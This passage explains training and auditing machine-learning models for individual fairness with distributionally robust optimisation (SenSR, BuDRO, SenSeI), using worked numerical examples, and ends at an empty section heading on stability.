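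At any positive budget ε, some straight line with slope λ touches the curve V and lies on or above it everywhere else. So no plan can make the average loss minus λ times the average squared distance moved larger than V(ε) − λε. With no budget limit, an adversary maximises this difference by sending each person i to the point x where ℓ_i(x) − λ d_x(x_i, x)² is largest. The average of these largest values is therefore V(ε) − λε, and adding λε gives V(ε), so the bound is exact.

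At the optimum, λ is the rate at which the worst-case loss rises with the budget ε. In the example, raising ε by 0.001 would raise the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. If λ is zero, the budget already lets the adversary move everyone to where the loss is highest, so a larger budget would make no difference.

The formula can fail when the budget is exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a loss that is 0 at the point 0 and 1 everywhere else, with all the data at 0 and ordinary distance as the cost. The worst-case loss is 0 with no budget, because nothing can move, but it becomes 1 with any positive budget, because the adversary can move every point slightly away from 0.

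Yurochkin and colleagues cite Blanchet and Murthy for the dual, but the fair cost does not meet the conditions of that theorem. Blanchet and Murthy assume that the cost is always finite and is zero only between identical points. The fair cost is infinite between different labels and zero between two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name. The method is still valid because the proof by Zhang and colleagues allows both. Their proof requires only that the cost from any point to itself is zero, along with a technical condition that any finite dataset meets. Kuhn and colleagues also allow such costs in their definition of optimal transport. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, prove a separate version of the dual for costs built on causal models.

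### The unfair map

The search for each person also shows where the model does badly. Yurochkin and colleagues define the unfair map as

T_λ(x_i) = the x that maximises ℓ_i(x) − λ d_x(x_i, x)²

Along sensitive directions, the map moves a person for as long as the loss keeps rising, because this movement carries no penalty. Along other directions, it stops when moving further would add more to the penalty than to the loss. In the toy dataset with an underrepresented minority, the two groups lie side by side, and the map for ordinary logistic regression moves people sideways from the minority towards the majority, barely changing their vertical position.

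An auditor can compare each person with the profile the map sends them to. If the two differ mainly in their names, the model relies on names. If they differ mainly in qualifications, the higher loss may come from features the model is allowed to use.

Yurochkin and colleagues state that the worst-case dataset replaces each x_i with T_λ(x_i), but in general this needs a further condition. Blanchet and Murthy prove it when a worst case exists and each person has only one best destination at the optimal λ. Gao and Kleywegt prove that single destinations also suffice if the loss is concave and both the set of possible records and the transport cost are convex. The adversary can then replace two destinations with their average without raising the transport cost or lowering the loss. The loss of a neural network is generally not concave in its inputs.

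*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) gives an example in which the adversary must split a person's mass to cause any loss. The data consist of a single person at 0, the possible values go up to 2, and the transport cost is ordinary distance. The loss is zero up to 1 and then rises to 1 at 2. With a budget of 0.5, the adversary does best by moving a quarter of the person's mass to 2 and leaving the rest at 0, for an expected loss of 0.25. If the adversary had to move all the mass to one place, it could get no further than 0.5, where the loss is still zero.

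The adversary never needs to split more than one person. Gao and Kleywegt prove that whenever a worst case exists, there is one with at most n + 1 destinations for n people. There is only one budget, so the adversary can move people in full until the budget runs short, as it does with the seventh person in the earlier example. According to *On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls* (2020), some problems require n + 1 destinations. But one person carries only 1/n of the mass, so in a large dataset, sending that person to whichever of the two destinations uses less of the budget hardly changes the result. In the example with 100 people, it lowers the worst-case error rate from 6.18% to 6%.

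### A linear example

A model with two features shows how the adversary treats sensitive and relevant features differently. Suppose the loss is a·s + b·r, where s is a sensitive feature between −1 and 1, and r is a relevant feature that can take any value. Changing r to r′ costs (r − r′)², and changing s costs nothing.

For each person, the adversary maximises a·s′ + b·r′ − λ(r′ − r)². The largest possible value of a·s′ is |a|, which the adversary reaches by moving s to 1 if a is positive and to −1 if a is negative. The best choice of r′ is r + b/(2λ), where a further step would cost as much as it gains. This part contributes b·r + b²/(4λ). Averaging over people and adding λε gives

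λε + b·mean(r) + |a| + b²/(4λ)

For b ≠ 0, this is lowest at λ = |b|/(2√ε), so the worst-case loss is

b·mean(r) + |a| + |b|√ε

Let b = 1, mean(s) = 0 and mean(r) = 0.5, so the ordinary loss is 0.5 for any a. With ε = 0.01, the optimal dual variable is 5, and the adversary raises every r by 0.1. The table compares a model that relies on the sensitive feature with one that ignores it.

| ε | Worst-case loss, a = 2 | Worst-case loss, a = 0 |
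|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 2.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The sensitive weight adds 2 to the worst-case loss in every row, even when the budget is zero. The budget affects only how much the relevant weight adds. Training to minimise the worst-case loss therefore keeps a sensitive weight only if the improvement in fit makes up for the full amount that weight adds.

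Under ordinary Euclidean distance, changes in s would also count against the adversary's budget. For affine losses like this one, Gao and Kleywegt prove that the worst-case loss is then the ordinary loss plus the radius times the Euclidean norm of the weights. With a = 2 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.5 + 0.1 × √5, or about 0.72, provided that s does not reach its limits. With the fair metric and the same budget, the worst-case loss is 2.6.

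The penalty of |a| depends on the range of s. If the adversary could choose any s between −5 and 5, the penalty would be 5|a|, or 10 in the example. If s had no limits, the worst-case loss would be infinite for every model with a ≠ 0, whatever the budget. Yurochkin and colleagues assume a bounded feature space in their theory, but a developer still has to choose sensible bounds. If a gender column is coded as −1 or 1, for example, nobody in the data has a value of 5.

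Ehyaei and colleagues prove that this pattern also holds for linear models with several standard losses, when the features follow a linear causal model. If the sensitive attribute is bounded, the worst-case loss combines the average loss when each person's attribute takes its worst value with a term that grows with the radius and the relevant weights. If the attribute is unbounded, the model's weights on it must be zero, counting its effects through other features.

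An audit that measures only the rise in loss can miss a model's reliance on s. In the example, the rise is |a| − a·mean(s) + |b|√ε. If a is positive and everyone in the audit data has s = 1, the first two terms cancel, and the rise no longer shows that the model relies on s. In the hiring case, this would happen if the model made more errors on African American names and the auditor had collected only résumés with such names, though the worst-case loss would still be high.

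### Choosing the budget

In most uses of distributionally robust optimisation, the ball represents uncertainty about the population the sample came from. This uncertainty falls as the sample grows, so the radius usually shrinks too. Xue and colleagues keep the radius ε fixed and say only that it should be small. A fixed radius makes sense for fairness, because collecting more résumés does not change which applicants are comparable.

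Yurochkin and colleagues used ε = 0.1 for the task on positive and negative words and ε = 0.001 for Adult, the income dataset. They report that they did not need automated tuning because bad settings were easy to notice during training. Spread evenly, the Adult budget allows each person to move by about 0.03, which is about 3% of a standard deviation for numerical features such as age, since these were scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Changing occupation alters two columns by 1 each, a squared distance of up to 2, so the same budget could instead allow about one person in 2,000 to change occupation.

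A developer can reverse this calculation to choose ε. If losing a degree counts as a distance of 1, and the adversary should be able to take degrees from at most one applicant in 1,000, then ε should be at most 0.001. A larger ε penalises the model more for relying on qualifications, as the term |b|√ε in the linear example shows.

But a very small budget ε makes the result more sensitive to errors in the metric. Xue and colleagues prove that replacing one metric with another changes the worst-case loss by at most LηD²/√ε, where L limits how fast the loss can change with distance, D is the largest distance between two people, and η measures how much the two metrics disagree. Dividing ε by 100 makes this bound ten times larger.

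Suppose everyone in the linear example has s = 0, with a = 2 and b = 1 as before, and the developer's metric wrongly adds a term of 0.01 × (s − s′)² for changing s. With ε = 0.01, the adversary can still move everyone almost all the way to s = 1, and the worst-case loss is 2.50, close to the correct value of 2.60. With ε = 0.0001, the adversary can move s by only about 0.1, and the worst-case loss appears to be 0.70 instead of the correct 2.51. A metric learned from data will usually contain small errors of this kind, so ε has to be large enough for the adversary to move people freely despite them.

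## Training against the worst-case loss with gradient methods

The dual problem gives the worst-case loss of one fixed model. To train a model, Yurochkin and colleagues minimise the dual expression over the model's parameters θ as well as the multiplier λ. They call their algorithm Sensitive Subspace Robustness (SenSR). According to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *SenSR* (2019), the idea came from a reading group on adversarial robustness that the researchers attended while working on the theory of individual fairness. Each round of Yurochkin and colleagues' algorithm has four steps:

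1. Draw a batch of B people at random from the training data.
2. For each person in the batch, search for the point x* that maximises the loss minus λ times the squared fair distance. The person keeps their label.
3. Compute m, the average squared distance between the people and their points x*. Replace λ with max(0, λ − α(ε − m)), where α is a step size.
4. Compute the gradient of the average loss at the points x* with respect to θ, and move θ a small step in the opposite direction.

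An auditor who wants the worst-case loss of a finished model can repeat the first three steps and leave θ alone.

The third step raises λ if the average movement exceeds the budget ε and lowers it otherwise. In the linear example with b = 1 and ε = 0.01, the adversary raises the relevant feature r by 1/(2λ), and the best λ is 5. If λ starts at 2, the adversary moves everyone by 0.25, so m = 0.0625. With α = 10, λ rises to 2.525 after one round and to about 2.82 after two. If λ starts at 10, m is 0.0025, and λ falls by 0.075 in the first round. A multiplier that starts too high therefore falls slowly, and in the meantime the model trains against an adversary that uses only part of its budget. In IBM's *Source code for inFairness.fairalgo.sensr*, part of a later PyTorch library, λ starts at 1.

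### Why the gradient at the worst point is enough

The fourth step treats each worst point x* as fixed, although changing θ would also move it. Danskin's theorem justifies this. Suppose F(θ) is the maximum of f(θ, x) over x. By the chain rule, the derivative of F has two parts: the direct effect of θ on f, and the slope of f in x multiplied by the rate at which x* moves as θ changes. At a maximum inside the allowed range, the slope in x is zero, so the second part is zero too.

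For example, f = θx − x² has its maximum at x* = θ/2, where F = θ²/4. The derivative of F is θ/2. Holding x at θ/2 and differentiating θx − x² with respect to θ gives the same answer. The update of λ also relies on this theorem. With every x* held fixed, the derivative of the dual expression with respect to λ is ε − m.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the theorem to justify adversarial training of image classifiers. They acknowledge that its conditions do not quite hold, because their networks contain units that are not differentiable everywhere and their search finds only approximate maxima. In their experiments, the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

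The theorem also gives an ordinary gradient only when there is a single worst point or all the worst points have the same gradient. Under a fair metric, points can tie for worst at the very models the developer wants. In the linear example, the sensitive feature s lies between −1 and 1 and adds |a| to the worst-case loss, which has a kink at a = 0. Ignoring the rest of the loss, suppose a = 0.05 and the step size is 0.1. The worst value of s is 1, so the step takes a to −0.05. The worst value is then −1, so the next step takes a back to 0.05. The weight keeps alternating between these two values unless the step size shrinks over time.

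### The search in the released code

Yurochkin and colleagues split the search for x* into two stages. The first moves each person only along the sensitive subspace, where the transport cost is zero. The second starts from the resulting point and searches a short distance in all directions. If ε is zero, the code skips the second stage. Both stages use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients. The code resets the displacements to zero for each batch.

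| Setting | Positive and negative words | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Budget ε (squared distance) | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Step size, sensitive subspace | 0.1 | 10 |
| Number of steps, sensitive subspace | 10 | 50 |
| Step size, all directions | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Number of steps, all directions | 10 | 40 |
| Batch size | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Number of batches | 4,000 | 12,000 |

The model's own parameters have a step size of 0.001 in both tasks.

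A single search would have to use the same step size for two different kinds of direction. In the linear example, a plain gradient step of size κ multiplies the distance between r and its best value by 1 − 2λκ. With λ = 5, a step size of 0.1 reaches the best value in one step, while a step size of 0.3 doubles the error with each step. Movement along the sensitive direction is not penalised, so large steps are safe there.

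The failures that Yurochkin and colleagues report are consistent with this explanation. If the step size in the sensitive subspace is too small, training may not reduce unfairness, but a large one does not seem to hurt. If the step size in all directions is too large, the model may not learn its task, so Yurochkin and colleagues always set it to ε/10. A long search along sensitive directions magnifies the effect of any remaining reliance on them. For example, a weight of 0.01 changes a score by 5 over a distance of 500. A long search in relevant directions can erase the qualifications the model needs to make its predictions. In an extreme case, small image networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against a strong adversary ended up predicting the same class for every image.

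The number of steps also limits the search, because each Adam step rarely changes a number by much more than the step size. On Adult, the first stage can move roughly 500 units along a sensitive direction, but the second can change each feature by only about 0.004. More than 60 features would have to change by that much to use up the budget, a squared distance of 0.001, and the encoded dataset has only about 40. If this estimate is right, the adversary cannot use its full budget on Adult, the third step keeps lowering λ, and nearly all of the adversary's effect on the model comes from the first stage. The budget would allow a few people to change occupation, but the search could not move them far enough. On the word task, by contrast, the second stage can change each of the 300 numbers by about 0.1, and changing ten of them by that much uses the whole budget. Yurochkin and colleagues do not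 report how much of the budget the search used, so this is an inference from their settings.

The training batches also contain equal numbers of examples from each class. Only about 25% of the people in Adult earn at least $50,000, but they make up half of every batch. The Wasserstein ball used in training is therefore centred on a rebalanced version of the data, and its worst-case loss can differ from the worst-case loss around the original data.

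The documentation for IBM's later library, *inFairness.auditor.sensr_auditor module*, describes a simpler search with a single stage, one step size and plain gradient steps by default. If the loss has a slope of 0.001 along a sensitive direction and the step size is 10, a plain gradient step moves the person by 0.01, while Adam moves them by about 10. A developer who copies the settings from the original experiments into the library may therefore get a much weaker adversary.

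### A hard limit for each person

Mądry and colleagues use no multiplier. They set a hard limit on how far the adversary may change each pixel of an image, and search within it by the projected gradient method:

x_new = Π(x + α · sign(∇_x ℓ))

The search starts at a random allowed point. Each step changes every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection Π then moves any pixel outside its allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. For handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, each pixel could change by at most 0.3, and the search took 40 steps of 0.01. For small colour photographs, with values up to 255, the limit was 8 and the search took seven steps of 2. In both cases the steps add up to more than the limit, so the search can reach the edge of the allowed set from its centre, unlike the search in the second stage of SenSR on Adult.

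A gradient search may stop at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at nearby points but not the highest overall. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times for each of several images. The searches ended at points far apart, but the losses there were very similar, with no outliers. This suggests that a single search is often nearly as good as many.

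Longer searches still found more errors. On the digits, accuracy under attack was 93.2% with one search of 40 steps and 89.3% with 20 searches of 100 steps each. On the photographs, it fell from 50.0% with seven steps to 45.8% with 20. A short search can therefore make a model look more robust than it is. The experiments with restarts covered only small boxes around each image, so they provide little evidence about long searches along a sensitive direction.

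### Projecting onto a fair-metric ball

A developer can combine a hard limit with a fair metric, but both the step and the projection have to change. Doherty, Wicker and colleagues (2023), in *Individual Fairness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, do this for two attacks, which they use to test finished networks rather than to train them. Fair-FGSM takes a single step, and Fair-PGD takes several. They write the Mahalanobis distance as

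d(x, x′)² = (x − x′)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x′)

so S⁻¹ takes the place of the matrix Σ. The points within a distance ρ of a person form an ellipsoid. Doherty and colleagues change feature i by ρ√S_ii, which is the furthest the ellipsoid extends along that feature, with the sign that raises the loss. Moving every feature this far at once usually overshoots, so they check the distance and, if necessary, search along a line for a point inside the ellipsoid.

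Suppose there are two features, S has diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of 0.8, and ρ = 0.1. If the attack raises one feature by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, the distance is 0.316, more than three times the limit, because the metric assigns large distances to changes that move these two features in opposite directions. Multiplying the whole change by 0.1/0.316 brings the point back to the edge of the allowed region, with each feature changed by about 0.032.

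The metric in SenSR needs a different projection. The matrix I − P has no inverse, so S does not exist, and the allowed set is a tube that extends infinitely along the sensitive directions. The developer can use the projector P to split off the sensitive part of the change, keep it, and shrink only the rest. Shrinking the whole change would needlessly shorten the sensitive part.

With the earlier sensitive direction (0.6, 0.8), a change of (5, 0) splits into a sensitive part, (1.8, 2.4), and a remainder, (3.2, −2.4), of length 4. If the limit on fair distance is 1, the projection keeps the sensitive part and divides the remainder by 4 to get (0.8, −0.6), so the projected change is (2.6, 1.8). Shrinking the whole change to the same fair distance would give (1.25, 0), which keeps only a quarter of the sensitive movement. If the features also have upper and lower bounds, as they should when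 sensitive movement adds nothing to the fair distance, the projection must keep the features within them too.

### When the search has only one peak

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) fixes λ in advance. Its training loop is SenSR's without the third step. The developer no longer controls the budget, because the adversary moves people until moving them further would raise the penalty more than the loss, but a large enough λ makes the inner search easy.

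Suppose the loss is smooth in the features, with curvature (second derivative) at most L in every direction. Sinha and colleagues require the transport cost to have curvature at least 1 in every direction, so the loss minus λ times the cost has curvature at most L − λ. If L = 4 and λ = 6, this is at most −2 everywhere. The function then has a single peak, and each gradient step with a suitable step size reduces the remaining error by at least a fixed percentage.

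Under this condition, Sinha and colleagues prove that training converges. After T steps, the average squared gradient of the training objective is at most a constant divided by √T, plus a term for errors in the inner search. A small gradient means training has nearly settled, though not necessarily on the best model. Their method takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

The guarantee covers only fairly small changes, because it requires a large λ, which heavily penalises movement. When λ is small, Sinha and colleagues call their method a heuristic like the others. On the handwritten digits, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images at the λ they chose. Their method matched or beat the other methods against changes too small to notice, but did worse than them against large ones. The guarantee also requires a smooth network. For networks with ReLU units, which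 have a kink at zero, Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst point is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

The argument fails for the fair metric, even if the network is smooth. For any direction v in the sensitive subspace, vᵀ(I − P)v = 0, so the cost has no curvature along v. Subtracting λ times the cost therefore does not change the loss's curvature along v, whatever the value of λ. This is an inference from the assumptions of Sinha and colleagues, who do not discuss costs of zero between different records. They do extend their results to infinite costs, for instance for changing a label, but an infinite cost prevents the adversary from moving in a direction, whereas a zero cost lets it move any distance.

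Suppose a network's loss has two peaks along a sensitive feature s, one of 0.5 at s = 1 and one of 2 at s = −4. A search that starts at s = 0 may climb to the lower peak and stop, and no choice of λ will prevent this. The training step then corrects the smaller weakness and misses the larger one. This cannot happen with logistic regression, because the score is linear and the loss rises steadily in one direction up to the bounds. But Yurochkin and colleagues train neural networks in both of their experiments.

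Adding a transport cost for sensitive changes would restore the guarantee only if that cost were fairly large. If a sensitive change of length t has a transport cost of μt², the penalty has a curvature of 2λμ, which must exceed L. With L = 4 and λ = 5, μ must be greater than 0.4. The transport cost of changing a name would then be more than 40% of that of a relevant change of the same length, which defeats the purpose of the metric. A more practical remedy is to start the search from several points along the sensitive directions. If the attribute takes only a few values, or the developer has a list of names, the code can try each one and keep the worst.

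### Decision trees

Trying a fixed list of alternatives also works for models that have no useful gradients. Gradient boosting, which is popular for tabular data such as credit records, builds a model as a sum of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. A tree assigns the same score to everyone between two thresholds, so a tiny change to a record usually leaves the score unchanged and occasionally makes it jump. Gradients therefore can't guide the search.

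*Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* (Vargo, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2021) lets the adversary move people only to records already in the training data. Let R_ij be the model's loss on the features of person i with the label of person j, and let C_ij be the squared fair distance between them. As before, the adversary chooses how much mass Π_ij to move from j to i, and maximises the total loss Σ R_ij Π_ij subject to the budget Σ C_ij Π_ij ≤ ε. Because the list of destinations is finite, this is a linear programme, and solving it requires only scores from the model.

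Suppose that two résumés differ only in the name, both have the label "hire", and the model gives Emily a 0.9 probability of "hire" and Lakisha 0.5. Their losses are 0.11 and 0.69. The distance between the résumés is zero, so Emily's mass can move to Lakisha's résumé, which raises the loss. Lakisha's résumé then has the weight of both, and the next tree is fitted mainly to raise its score. If Lakisha's label were "reject", Emily's mass would have to move to a copy of Lakisha's résumé labelled "hire", which the data doesn't contain. Vargo and colleagues therefore include every record twice, once with each label, and use Π to weight the copies.

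To fit the next tree, boosting needs the derivative of the worst-case loss with respect to each person's score, not their features. Danskin's theorem applies here too, so we can hold the worst-case weights fixed and compute this derivative as a weighted sum of ordinary derivatives of the loss. Vargo and colleagues' method, BuDRO, alternates between finding the weights and adding one tree.

The linear programme has n² variables, or about 1.3 billion when the training set is 80% of Adult. Vargo and colleagues instead find λ from random batches, as SenSR does, and then send each person j to the record i with the largest R_ij − λC_ij. This second step takes time proportional to n², or to nm if the developer lists at most m nearest neighbours for each person in advance.

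The restriction weakens the adversary. If the training data contain only résumés with white names, the adversary cannot move people to other names, so BuDRO cannot detect that the model relies on names. Vargo and colleagues prove that if the data cover the whole feature space, the gap between the restricted and the full worst-case loss shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of people in the data and d is roughly the number of dimensions in which people vary under the fair metric. For 10,000 people, this factor is 0.1 when d is 2 but 0.63 when d is 10, so the gap may still be wide with a large dataset.

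Vargo and colleagues tested BuDRO on Adult, COMPAS data about reoffending, and 1,000 German credit records. They measured consistency, the share of people whose prediction stays the same when certain attributes change. The table gives averages over ten random splits of the data. It reports balanced accuracy (the average of the two classes' accuracies) for Adult and German credit, and plain accuracy for COMPAS.

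| Dataset and changed attribute | Accuracy, ordinary boosting | Accuracy, BuDRO | Consistency, ordinary boosting | Consistency, BuDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, marital status and gender | 72.3% | 71.5% | 92.0% | 97.4% |
| Adult, gender and race | 84.4% | 81.5% | 91.3% | 95.7% |
| Adult, husband or wife | 84.4% | 81.5% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| COMPAS, gender | 67.7% | 65.2% | 94.4% | 100% |
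| COMPAS, race | 67.7% | 65.2% | 98.1% | 100% |

BuDRO lowers accuracy by one to three percentage points. On Adult and COMPAS, the clear gains are for gender and race, which are already sensitive attributes in the metric. Consistency on Adult barely improves when the relationship feature is switched between husband and wife, which only correlates with gender.

The German credit result is better evidence that the benefit can extend beyond the listed attributes. Vargo and colleagues built the metric from age alone, yet predictions became more consistent when marital status and gender changed. On this dataset, BuDRO had higher consistency and balanced accuracy than projecting out the sensitive directions before ordinary boosting, which scored 96.0% and 69.8% respectively.

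## Penalising changes in the output instead of the loss

SenSR and BuDRO both search for altered records on which the model's loss is high. An auditor who swaps the name on a résumé, however, may only want to know whether the score changes. Yurochkin and Sun build this comparison into training with Sensitive Set Invariance (SenSeI), which keeps the ordinary training loss and adds a penalty for the largest average change in output that an adversary can cause within a budget.

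### The largest average change

The adversary again chooses a coupling Π. Its rows must add up to the distribution of people in the data, while its columns may add up to anything. The penalty is

R(h) = max over Π of E_Π[d_y(h(x), h(x′))], subject to E_Π[d_x(x, x′)] ≤ ε

The formula compares each person's output before and after the move, and does not involve labels. A model satisfies distributional individual fairness (DIF) with tolerance δ if R(h) ≤ δ. (Wicker and colleagues later gave the same name to a different definition.)

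This formula limits the average distance, but Yurochkin and Sun use the squared fair distance in their experiments, as in SenSR. They measure the change in output as the mean squared difference between logits, the raw numbers that a classifier converts into probabilities, so the tolerance δ applies to squared changes. Equal changes in logits can produce very different changes in probability. With two classes, raising the log-odds by 1 increases a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.99 only to 0.996.

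The penalty can detect a model's dependence on a sensitive feature when an audit of the loss misses it. Suppose a model's output is 2s + r, where s is a sensitive feature between −1 and 1 and r is a relevant feature. The adversary can change s at no transport cost, while the transport cost of changing r is the squared distance. If everyone in the data has s = 1 and the loss rises with s, the adversary cannot raise the loss by changing s. But it can move everyone to s = −1, which changes the output by 4. With ε = 0.01 it can also move r by 0.1, so R(h) is 4.1. For a model that outputs r alone, R(h) is 0.1.

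The dual problem has the same form as before, with the change in output in place of the loss:

R(h) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + (1/n) Σ_i max over x of [d_y(h(x_i), h(x)) − λ d_x(x_i, x)] }

Yurochkin and Sun prove this for models whose outputs vary continuously with the record. The adversary can always leave a person's record unchanged, so the maximum for each person is never negative, and the best λ is at most R(h)/ε. If the outputs are probabilities and ε is 0.01, the best λ is at most 100. Yurochkin and Sun also use this limit on λ to bound the difference between the penalty on a sample and on the population.

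### A penalty with an adjustable weight

SenSeI minimises L(h) + ρR(h), where L(h) is the ordinary average loss and ρ is a weight the developer chooses. Its training rounds resemble those of SenSR, but the search for x* maximises the change in output minus λ times the transport cost, so the search needs no label. The model's update combines the gradient of the ordinary loss on the original records with ρ times the gradient of the change in output. The penalty pulls the outputs on the original and altered records towards each other, whereas SenSR pulls the output on an altered record towards the recorded label.

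If the change in output is a squared difference, both the difference and its gradient are zero at the original record, so a gradient search starting there would not move. Starting at a small random displacement from the record avoids this.

The effect of ρ is easiest to see with the two résumés that differ only in the name, where the employer marked Emily's "hire" and Lakisha's "reject". Suppose these are the only two names, changing the name costs nothing, ε is zero, and the penalty is the squared difference in log-odds. Minimising L(h) + ρR(h) then gives these probabilities of "hire":

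| Weight ρ | Emily | Lakisha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | approaches 1 | approaches 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

SenSR has no such range of settings. Even with a budget of zero, its adversary can give each résumé whichever name has the higher loss under the recorded label, and the worst-case loss is lowest when both probabilities are 0.5. Yurochkin and Sun saw the same pattern on synthetic data, where people on the same horizontal line were comparable but the labels varied along the line. SenSeI's decision boundary gradually became horizontal as they raised ρ, while SenSR's was already horizontal at ε = 0.

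DIF does not require accuracy, unlike DRF, the fairness notion that Yurochkin and colleagues use in SenSR. A constant model satisfies DIF however badly it predicts, so only the ordinary loss in SenSeI's objective trains the model to predict accurately. As in SenSR, that loss can preserve a bias in the labels, for instance if the employer's files contain only Lakisha's rejected résumé.

Yurochkin and Sun call their condition, DIF, stronger than DRF, the condition SenSR enforces. They are right about how much the loss can rise, because a small change in the output can't raise the loss much unless the loss is very sensitive to the output. But DRF also limits the loss itself, so a constant model can satisfy DIF and still fail DRF.

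An earlier method, counterfactual logit pairing, also penalises differences in logits. It replaces an identity word in a comment, such as "gay", with another picked at random from a list, and compares the model's logits on the two versions. It has no effect on comments without a listed word, and Yurochkin and Sun could not apply it to the Adult income data because it was unclear what the altered versions should be. SenSeI needs only a fair metric, and it searches for the worst change instead of picking one at random.

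### One scale, on average

The original definition by Dwork and colleagues constrains every pair of people at every distance, whereas DIF limits only the average change, at one budget.

In the earlier example, 100 people lie 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 10 from a decision boundary. If the model outputs 0.6 on one side and 0.4 on the other, it violates the original definition for every constant L, because two people on opposite sides can be arbitrarily close. With an average squared distance of ε = 0.01, however, the adversary can move only 6.18 people across, so R(h) is 0.0618 × 0.2, or about 0.012, and the model satisfies DIF with a tolerance of 0.02. At ε = 0.25 the adversary can move about 19 people across, R(h) rises to 0.038, and the model fails at the same tolerance.

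DIF is stricter in another respect, because the adversary may again move some people further than others. If no one could move more than 0.1, the average change would be 0.002 instead of 0.012.

DIF also limits how many individuals can face a large change. For each person, let Δ be the largest change in output within a squared distance of ε. Moving everyone to the point where this change occurs keeps the average squared distance within ε, so the adversary may do it, and the average of Δ is therefore at most δ. If a share q of people have Δ ≥ τ, they alone contribute at least qτ to the average. It follows that

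q ≤ δ/τ

This is Markov's inequality. With δ = 0.01, the output can change by 0.1 or more between a person and someone comparable for at most 10% of people, and by 0.5 or more for at most 2%. The bound doesn't limit how many people can face changes of 0.01 or less.

The bound does not restrict who those people are. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, a model can satisfy DIF with δ = 0.01 while its output changes by 0.1 for every member of the minority and not at all for anyone else. If d_y is instead a squared difference, a change of 0.1 counts as 0.01, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows it for everyone. To limit changes of that size to 10% of people, the tolerance would have to be 0.001.

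### From scores to yes-or-no decisions

Many systems turn a score into a decision with a fixed threshold. Suppose a name change moves every applicant's score from 0.501 to 0.499. The average change is 0.002, but with a threshold of 0.5 every decision flips. A developer can measure DIF on the decisions, as the largest share of them that an adversary can flip. But a yes-or-no output has no useful gradient for training.

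Deciding by coin toss near the threshold does not guarantee individual fairness. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) examines classifiers that equalise error rates between groups by giving everyone in a band of scores the same fixed chance of acceptance. Even if the underlying score is individually fair, the chance of acceptance jumps at the edges of the band. If the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and the fixed chance is 50%, an applicant who scores 0.399 has no chance of acceptance, while one who scores 0.401 has a 50% chance.

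Drawing the threshold at random removes the jumps. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, study a classifier that draws one threshold uniformly between 0 and 1 and accepts everyone whose score reaches it. Applicants with scores of 0.62 and 0.58 get different decisions only if the threshold falls between them, which happens 4% of the time. This probability always equals the difference in scores, so any limit on the difference is also a limit on the probability. If the scores satisfy DIF with a tolerance of 0.01, the adversary can flip at most 1% of decisions on average, provided it chooses its moves before the threshold is drawn.

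Everyone has to share the same random threshold. With a separate one for each applicant, the same two people would get different decisions 48% of the time. But a shared threshold makes the number of acceptances unpredictable. If everyone scores 0.5, the classifier accepts either everybody or nobody. Wu and colleagues propose a compromise that tends to give nearby people the same threshold and distant people different ones. They also prove that a finite list of classifiers cannot remove the jumps completely. With 100 possible thresholds, some arbitrarily close pairs of people must still have at least about a 1% chance of getting different decisions.

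Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, look for the random threshold that causes the fewest errors when people can spend resources to improve their features once they know the rule. Zuo and Khalili prove that if differences between people always produce large enough differences in score, no fixed threshold satisfies the original definition, whatever the constant. A random threshold does satisfy it if its probability density stays below a cap, because a small rise in someone's score can then raise their chance of passing the threshold only slightly. The developer divides the possible thresholds into bins and uses a linear programme to find the best probability for each bin.

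On 5,000 simulated credit records, the largest ratio of difference in outcome to distance between people fell from 4.421 with a fixed threshold to 0.100 with a random one. The F1 score, an accuracy measure that reflects both missed positives and false alarms, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. On records of 18,692 law students, the same ratio fell from 3.164 to 0.561, but the F1 score fell from 0.680 to 0.587, and to 0.545 under a tighter cap. Zuo and Khalili use ordinary Euclidean distance. With a fair metric, the model's score would first have to stay constant along the sensitive directions, because a random threshold cannot correct a score that depends on names.

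Randomising can sacrifice little reward because it need not affect everyone. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) considers a system that repeatedly assigns people to one of two options and learns from the results. Under a fairness constraint with constant L, the best policy randomises only within a distance of 1/L from the boundary where both options are equally good. If L is 10, it randomises only for people within 0.1 of the boundary, for whom the worse option is only slightly worse. The total reward lost then depends on how many people are close to the boundary.

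How often the system draws a threshold also matters. Zuo and Khalili's classifier draws a new one for every decision. Wu and colleagues note that such a classifier may treat the same person differently on different occasions, and that people who can reapply may keep trying until they get a low threshold. They instead draw one threshold and keep it, which gives each person the same decision every time. But two nearly identical people on either side of that threshold then always get different decisions, so the fairness guarantee holds only on average over the possible draws.

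### Individual and group fairness as stability

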